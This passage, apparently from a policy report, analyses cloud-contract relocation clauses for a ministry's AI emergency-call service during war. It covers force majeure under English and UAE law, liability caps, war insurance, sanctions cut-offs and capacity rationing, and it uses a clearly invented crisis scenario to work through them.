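A drone hits one of the Warsaw region's zones at 03:00 on Friday, and a second zone fails at 08:00. Customers whose contracts require the loss of two zones before they can give an order now do so, and machines in Madrid become scarce. The provider reduces its own workloads and serves emergency services first. Even so, the ministry has only five of its six extra machines when the 24-hour deadline passes. One machine is still running the small model, and the other six can process 1,800 of the 2,400 calls in the busiest hour. The small model scores the rest, and the ministry records a missed deadline.

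At 07:00 that morning, the ministry told its regulators where the service was. One regulator is investigating a death that followed a wrongly sorted call, and its inspectors log in from Kraków and read the records they need.

An AI developer with the same clause also orders a move on Friday, under 2.1(d). A week earlier, its regulator had stopped one of its models. The provider moves the developer's other services and stores an encrypted copy of the stopped model, but refuses to start it.

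At 03:00 on Saturday, Polish defence staff warn that data centres in Germany may be the next targets. The ministry suspends Frankfurt with a one-line message, and the provider begins copying to Dublin. Copying the compressed 1 TB model takes about 27 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s line running at half speed, and the provider then copies the databases.

Then a power failure disables two zones in Madrid at 14:00, and the service stops. The mobile network in Warsaw is down and none of the five Authorised Persons answers, so at 14:10 the provider starts the move to Dublin on its own. The copy there is only 20 seconds behind, but the ministry has reserved no machines in Dublin, and the provider cannot supply one until 17:30. The provider has met its four-hour deadline, but the dispatchers have had to sort calls by hand for three and a half hours, seven times their limit.

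At 09:00 on Sunday, with Madrid stable again, the deputy at the Polish embassy there orders the service moved back. By 21:00, when the 72 hours end, Madrid is handling the calls and Dublin is on standby. The extra machines have cost at most about $11,000. Reserving one machine in Dublin would have cost about $210,000 a year and spared the dispatchers most of Saturday afternoon's disruption.

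## Enforcing the clause during the crisis

In the invented crisis, the provider missed one deadline but otherwise did what it had promised. A real provider might run out of machines, receive a government order not to help, or claim that the war excuses it. The ministry might then lose its service that night and win a lawsuit over it only years later.

### War as an excuse

Cloud contracts usually excuse a party when war stops it from performing. Under AWS's customer agreement, neither party is liable for a delay or failure that results from a cause beyond its reasonable control, such as war, terrorism, government orders, power cuts or telecommunications failures. The clause does not cover payments, so a customer whose banks have closed still owes its fees. The July 2025 version of Google Cloud's terms also lists war and terrorism, and Microsoft's customer agreement has contained a similar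 clause.

Google's terms excuse a failure only "to the extent caused by" the event. If a provider supplies machines ten hours late and the war caused six of those hours, the provider is still responsible for the other four. AWS's wording is less clear on this point. Neither clause requires the provider to warn the customer, look for another way to perform, or show that the war was unforeseeable.

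The destruction of a data centre in Warsaw should not excuse a failure to start the service in Madrid, because engineers in Dublin can still do that work. A shortage of machines in Madrid is harder. The provider could argue that the shortage also results from the war, since customers fleeing Warsaw caused it. The ministry would reply that a duty triggered by an attack is worthless if the attack also excuses it. A court might well agree, but it is safer to settle the point in the contract by adding a twelfth part to the ministry's clause:

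> 12.1 War, attack or loss of power in the home country excuses the Provider only from work that it cannot do elsewhere.
>
> 12.2 Demand from other customers does not excuse the Provider from supplying machines that the Customer has reserved.
>
> 12.3 If the Provider relies on force majeure, it shall telephone the Customer within 30 minutes, explain which duty it cannot perform and why, and perform its other duties.
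>
> 12.4 The Provider shall carry out a Relocation Order before disputing it.
>
> 12.5 This schedule takes precedence over the force majeure, liability and service level terms of the main agreement.

An attack on Madrid could still excuse the provider there, but it would then have to try Frankfurt or Dublin.

### How English courts treat the excuse

The outcome also depends on the governing law. AWS's standard agreement puts both Polish and Gulf customers under Luxembourg law and the courts of Luxembourg City. Luxembourg's civil code has its own force majeure rules, so the ministry's lawyers would need to check part 12 against them. Large customers sometimes negotiate a different law. English law governs many commercial contracts in the Gulf, including cloud agreements, according to *The Middle East Conflict* (Hakim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

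English law has no general rule of force majeure, so a provider can rely only on the words of its contract. Courts distinguish between clauses that excuse a party when an event prevents performance and those that also cover hindrance or delay. Higher costs alone do not excuse a provider under the first kind. If the provider could supply Madrid by paying overtime or buying more network capacity, the war has not prevented it from performing.

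The provider must also prove that the war caused its failure. Pinsent Masons' *Why force majeure analysis differs in the UAE and England* describes a 2023 case in which a company missed its minimum volumes on a ferry service. The court assumed that Brexit could count as force majeure, but the company could not show that Brexit had prevented it from performing. A year earlier, a court upheld the termination of a rugby broadcasting contract because the contract listed epidemics and covered hindrance and delay. A provider whose clause similarly covered hindrance and delay would find it much easier to excuse a late relocation.

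Naming the foreign regions in the contract also matters. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), sanctions threatened to delay a customer's dollar payments to a shipowner, and the customer offered euros instead. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse the euros and still rely on force majeure, because reasonable efforts to overcome the problem did not include accepting something the contract had not promised. By similar reasoning, a provider that had promised service only in Warsaw might not have to provide it in Madrid. Listing Madrid in the contract makes service there part of the promise.

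If a contract has no force majeure clause, the provider may argue frustration, a doctrine that ends a contract when an event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different. Hakim and colleagues point out that frustration ends the whole contract, but the ministry wants the Spanish part to continue after the Polish part has stopped. Courts are reluctant to apply the doctrine where the parties have written their own rules, which is another reason to include part 12.

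### The Dubai judgments and the case against providers

In the UAE, both statute and contract govern force majeure. K&L Gates' *Conflict in the Middle East* (2026) explains that under the 1985 Civil Code, a contract ends automatically if an event makes performance impossible. If only part becomes impossible, that part ends and the rest continues, but the party that cannot perform may terminate the whole contract by giving notice.

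Under that last rule, a provider that lost its Dubai region might claim the right to end the entire contract, including the duties in Frankfurt that the relocation clause depends on. A customer with a contract under the old code should have the provider waive that right, as far as the law allows.

Abuwasel, the lawyer who warned that moving workloads out of a wrecked building is hard, argues that UAE law could make providers pay for the Gulf outages. He relies on three 2017 Dubai judgments in a single dispute, at first instance, on appeal and by the Court of Cassation. An operator had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace in 2015, during the war in Yemen.

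As Abuwasel describes the judgments, the operator had promised the flight itself, not just care in arranging it. It could not rely on force majeure because anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should expect military disruption. Military intervention had made the flight impossible, so the contract was dissolved and the operator bore the loss. Abuwasel concludes that cloud providers would likewise have to refund their customers and absorb their own costs unless their contracts expressly shift the risk of military disruption.

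This is one lawyer's extrapolation from an aviation dispute. Many Gulf customers signed their cloud contracts before the war began on 28 February 2026, so a court might treat the strikes as less foreseeable than an airspace closure during a war already under way. A later Dubai case also supports the opposite conclusion. In 2024 the Court of Cassation accepted Russia's invasion of Ukraine as force majeure in a dispute over two containers bound for Odesa, because the war had been unforeseeable when the parties signed and had made the shipment impossible. The customer recovered neither its freight charges nor damages.

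The two decisions are compatible if the outcome depends on when the contract was signed. Al Tamimi & Company's *COVID-19 and force majeure* cites two Dubai judgments from 2014 that also require the event to be unforeseeable and unavoidable. A provider that signed a new Gulf contract in April 2026 would therefore have more trouble claiming the war as force majeure than one that signed in 2023.

A second weakness in Abuwasel's argument is that UAE courts generally enforce force majeure clauses, as K&L Gates notes. AWS's clause names war. That may not be specific enough for Abuwasel, but a judge could not simply ignore the clause.

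UAE law may not govern the contract. AWS's standard terms apply Luxembourg law to a customer in Dubai. Google's terms apply Californian law to customers in the UAE and Bahrain, with arbitration seated in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own courts. The seat determines which courts supervise the arbitration but doesn't change the law governing the contract.

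Abuwasel's argument fits local software suppliers better. Suppose a Dubai company runs payroll software on AWS and its customer contracts are under UAE law. If a court treated the service as a promised result, the company might have to refund its customers, while AWS's terms protected AWS from a matching claim. Such a supplier needs its own copy abroad as much as its customers do.

### New legislation, but no known ruling

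The UAE replaced its Civil Code on 1 June 2026. The new code applies to contracts concluded from that date, according to REVERA's *UAE New Civil Code*, so the old code should still govern most disputes over the March outages. Chambers' *UAE Civil Transactions Law* lists force majeure and hardship among the areas with the most significant practical changes. Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) describes many of the code's changes as clarifications of existing law. Anyone signing a contract now should have a UAE lawyer check the new provisions, because the 2017 and 2024 judgments interpret the old ones.

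Abuwasel, K&L Gates, Pinsent Masons, and Hakim and colleagues cite no judgment on the 2026 cloud losses, but they all wrote before June, too early for many claims to have reached a court. Some rulings may never become public. Google's Gulf terms, for example, make any arbitration confidential, including the fact that it exists.

### What the customer could recover

Suppose a bank pays its provider $6 million a year and loses $2 million for each day it is offline. A ten-day outage costs it $20 million.

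| Possible source of money | Most it could pay | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit for a full month | $0.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Damages capped at 12 months' fees | $6 million | $14 million |
| Damages under a separate $20 million cap | $20 million | None, if the bank can prove its loss |

A service credit is a discount on a later bill that a provider gives when it misses its promised availability. The bank may not get even the $0.5 million, because AWS's service level agreements generally exclude outages caused by force majeure. In an older agreement for its Dataflow service, Google calls credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" if Google misses the availability target.

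AWS and Google cap most liability at 12 months' fees, as did Microsoft's older *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions*. A customer will often recover less than the cap. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, the value of the customer's content and the unavailability of its services, apart from service credits. Google excludes lost revenue and profits. The AWS cap counts only fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. If the bank paid $600,000 of its $6 million for the standby that failed, AWS could argue that the cap is $600,000.

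For customers with accounts in the EU, the exclusions and caps in AWS's terms do not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If AWS deliberately gave the Polish ministry's reserved machines to a customer that offered more money, the ministry would have a good argument for full damages. A bank in Dubai with the same standard agreement doesn't have that exception.

A relocation clause needs its own cap and an agreed sum for delay, so that the customer doesn't have to prove its losses hour by hour. The bank could ask for $250,000 for every three hours of delay, up to $20 million. English courts generally enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in performance. The provider will charge for the risk. If it estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount, it needs $400,000 a year to cover the expected cost, which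 adds almost 7% to the bank's fees.

The ministry could negotiate the same terms, but its main loss would be delayed ambulances, which money can't undo. It also can't pressure AWS by withholding fees, because the standard agreement requires payment in full even if the customer has a claim of its own.

### War exclusions in insurance

Ordinary property and business interruption policies often exclude acts of war. Hakim and colleagues warn that both cloud providers and their customers may therefore have large uninsured losses from the Gulf strikes. Many business interruption policies also pay only when something damages the customer's own property. The servers belong to the provider, so the customer needs cover that extends to damage to its suppliers' property.

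Specialised war-risk policies exist, but Abuwasel says they are complex and underwriters contest them heavily. Even a valid policy may leave much of a loss uncovered. If the bank's policy has a two-day waiting period and a $10 million limit, and the eight insured days cost $16 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the bank bears the other half of its $20 million total loss. Before buying, the bank should ask whether the insurer would pay for a move made on a warning, before any damage has occurred.

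Customers may not be able to get compensation from the attacker either. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, American forces cut the telegraph cables of a British company that had been carrying official Spanish messages under its concession. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects claims against states over the 2026 strikes to fail for similar reasons.

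### Waiting for a court

A court can order a provider to perform, and in a real emergency some judges will hear an application the same day, but the ministry's dispatchers can manage for only 30 minutes. Before the hearing, the ministry would have to find a lawyer in the right country and assemble its evidence. It would then have to persuade the judge that damages would not be enough. English judges are also cautious about ordering a company to carry on a complicated activity, because they may have to supervise it.

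Google's Gulf terms require the parties to spend 30 days trying to settle before arbitration, but let them ask any competent court for an urgent order in the meantime. Arbitration follows the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), which also provide for an emergency arbitrator. The LCIA aims to appoint one within three days, and the arbitrator then has up to 14 days to decide. That may be fast enough to settle who keeps a standby site for the next year, but it is far too slow for evacuating workloads.

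A lawsuit can still put pressure on a provider. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled, about eight days after cutting them off. An office might manage for eight days without its usual email, but an emergency call service needs a backup it can switch on itself.

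Even a judge who rules within an hour cannot supply accelerators in Madrid or recover data from a destroyed disk. Paragraph 12.4 is therefore more useful than a right to sue, provided the provider obeys it. The parties can also appoint a technical expert who is on call at all hours and decides within an hour whether an order meets the agreed conditions. If the expert is wrong, a court can correct the payments later.

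### Government orders to the provider

A provider that wants to help may not be allowed to. Governments can interfere in at least four ways:

- Sanctions can forbid a provider to serve a customer.
- An export ban can stop it from sending chips, software or replacement parts to the receiving country.
- By requisition, the host government can take over the machines or the building.
- A priority order requires the provider to serve the government's chosen customers first.

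Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of others, and the Act protects them from damages claims for complying. It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to claim accelerators that an American company's subsidiary runs in Spain. Spain also has its own emergency powers. Hakim and colleagues expect that the Gulf conflict could also lead to orders to prioritise local supply.

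The provider's own terms may let it terminate service when the law does not require it to. AWS, for example, can terminate at the "requests" of governmental entities, even without a binding order. Google can terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that continuing any service the customer uses would break the law. AWS also has customers promise that neither they nor their banks are under sanctions, so sanctions on a customer's bank could put the customer in breach.

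The ministry should try to limit these rights to binding orders. It should also try to require the provider to suspend as little as the law allows and to keep the ministry's data retrievable for as long as the law permits. An article on Conventus Law, a legal news site, advises customers and providers to agree in advance who bears the losses from government intervention. Some contracts cover this in a separate change-in-law clause, which often gives a supplier more relief than force majeure does, including extra money. The ministry needs to check that a provider cannot use that clause to avoid part 12.

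### Russia in 2022

Cloud companies withdrew from Russia in stages. By 10 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped accepting new cloud contracts there but had not cut off all existing customers, as Haider and Modrich (2022) reported for S&P Global. One analyst they interviewed thought a full cut-off would inevitably follow. Another warned that companies that cut off customers on their own initiative could breach their contracts, which could become expensive.

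Some Russian customers kept certain services for two more years. In March 2024 the Russian software reseller Softline said that Microsoft was about to cut off Russian companies' access to dozens of cloud products because of EU sanctions. The delay gave those customers time to leave, but customers elsewhere cannot count on a delay, since a government can write sanctions that take effect immediately.

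Russian companies that waited until the 2022 invasion to sign up with Amazon or Microsoft had no such grace period and could not become customers. The ministry should therefore open and pay for an account with a second provider now, even if it uses the account only for drills.

The Russian government itself was little affected. It did not host its systems on Western platforms, according to an analyst quoted by Haider and Modrich, and Amazon said it had a policy of not doing business with that government. Humanitarian groups asked President Biden to consider how a cut-off would affect ordinary Russians, and sought a general licence for personal communications. An allied government could ask for a similar exemption for emergency services before any sanctions apply, though it might not get one.

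### The International Criminal Court in 2025

Sanctions can also cut off one person while the rest of an organisation keeps working. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

What happened is disputed. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both reports may be true, because one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. It is unclear who decided to disconnect the official and whether the court had a real choice. The case is good evidence that sanctions can cut an official off from an American company's service,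 but only weak evidence that a provider would shut down a whole institution.

The ministry's clause depends on five Authorised Persons. If a foreign government imposed sanctions on one of them, the provider might refuse to take that person's call. The ministry should be able to replace a person on the list immediately, though that would not help if the sanctions covered the whole ministry.

### Microsoft's European commitments

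Microsoft has made the best-known promise to resist a government cut-off. In April 2025 it announced that if any government ordered it to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, it would promptly contest the order by every available legal means, including in court. It said it would put this promise in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

Microsoft also planned for losing such a case. It said it would arrange for European partners to keep services running, and that it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal rights to use it. Contesting an order could gain customers time if a judge suspended the order during the case. Otherwise, Microsoft might have to comply at once and argue afterwards.

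Microsoft's binding promise is to governments and the European Commission, so a private hospital or bank should not assume that its own contract contains it. The announcement was about an order to suspend European operations, and it is less clear what Microsoft would do about sanctions on a single customer or official. A ministry should ask for wording that covers both cases.

Besides the code in Switzerland, a partner would need data centres, engineers who know the system, security updates and the customer's data. The arrangement would therefore not help a ministry whose only copy of its data was in a destroyed building. The order might also forbid Microsoft from helping the partner, and the partner's accelerators would probably still depend on American chips and software. The ministry should ask the partner to run the call-sorting service for a day without any help from Microsoft. Until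 a partner passes this test, the ministry should treat the arrangement as a useful backup, not a working second provider.

### When many customers claim the same help

Rationing can keep a customer from getting the capacity its clause promises, even if no government intervenes and the provider accepts its duties. Suppose 20 customers each request six AI machines in Madrid, and the provider has 50 free. If it shares them equally, each customer gets two or three. With two of these and the two it had already reserved, the ministry could run the compressed model at 1,200 calls an hour, half its peak load.

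If emergency services come first and five of the 20 customers qualify, those five get all 30 machines they need, and the other 15 customers share the remaining 20. If ten qualify, they need 60 machines but only 50 are available, so even the highest priority does not guarantee a customer enough machines.

A provider can run short of engineers before it runs short of machines. If 120 customers each need one engineer for four hours and the provider has 30 available, the last 30 customers wait 12 hours for help to begin. AWS's customer agreement does not specify who gets such help first, so the company could start with its largest accounts, the easiest moves or whoever called first. Customers whose software can switch sites automatically do not have to wait for an engineer.

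A provider that has promised the same machines to several customers may find it hard to use the crisis as a legal excuse for not supplying them. In a 1990 English case, *The Super Servant Two*, a company had agreed to move a drilling rig on one of two vessels. The vessel it meant to use sank, and it had committed the other to different customers. The Court of Appeal held that the contract was not frustrated, because the company had chosen which customers to serve. The company could still rely on its force majeure clause if the sinking was not due to negligence. A relocation customer might win damages on the same reasoning, but damages would not increase the number of machines available in Madrid.

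The independent audit in paragraph 11.3 can reveal overselling before a crisis. A customer should also ask how the provider would choose between two customers with equal rights, and have the answer written into the contract. If the provider refuses to answer, the customer should rely only on the machines it has already reserved.

### Protection for each kind of failure

None of the following protections covers every failure, so a critical service needs several of them:

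| Failure | Best protection | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The provider claims that war excuses it | A running copy already abroad | Changes made since the last update, and an attack on the receiving site |
| The provider does not act and no court can order it to in time | Credentials and recovery scripts that the customer holds | A suspended account, or no free machines |
| Other customers take the capacity | Machines reserved and paid for in advance | Destruction, requisition or a government priority order |
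| Sanctions or a suspension order stop the provider | A second provider under another government, with its own copy of the data and keys | Sanctions by that government, and shortages of chips or software updates |
| The host government takes the machines or cuts the power | An agreement between the two governments | A host that breaks the agreement, or an attack on its territory |
| Damages are too small | A higher liability cap and war-risk insurance | Lost lives and records |

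The site with the second provider can be much smaller than the first. One AI machine, at about $210,000 a year, could run the small model and give every call a first score. The ministry would also have to pay for storage and for engineers to keep two versions of the service up to date. For a government that considers a political cut-off a serious risk, this is probably a better use of money than a second full-size site with the same provider.

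An agreement with Spain could exempt the ministry's listed machines from requisition and treat its call service like a Spanish emergency service during power cuts. It should name an official in each country who can resolve a problem by telephone at any hour. Spain could not promise that the United States would not interfere with an American provider, so the ministry would need a separate assurance from Washington or a second provider outside American control.
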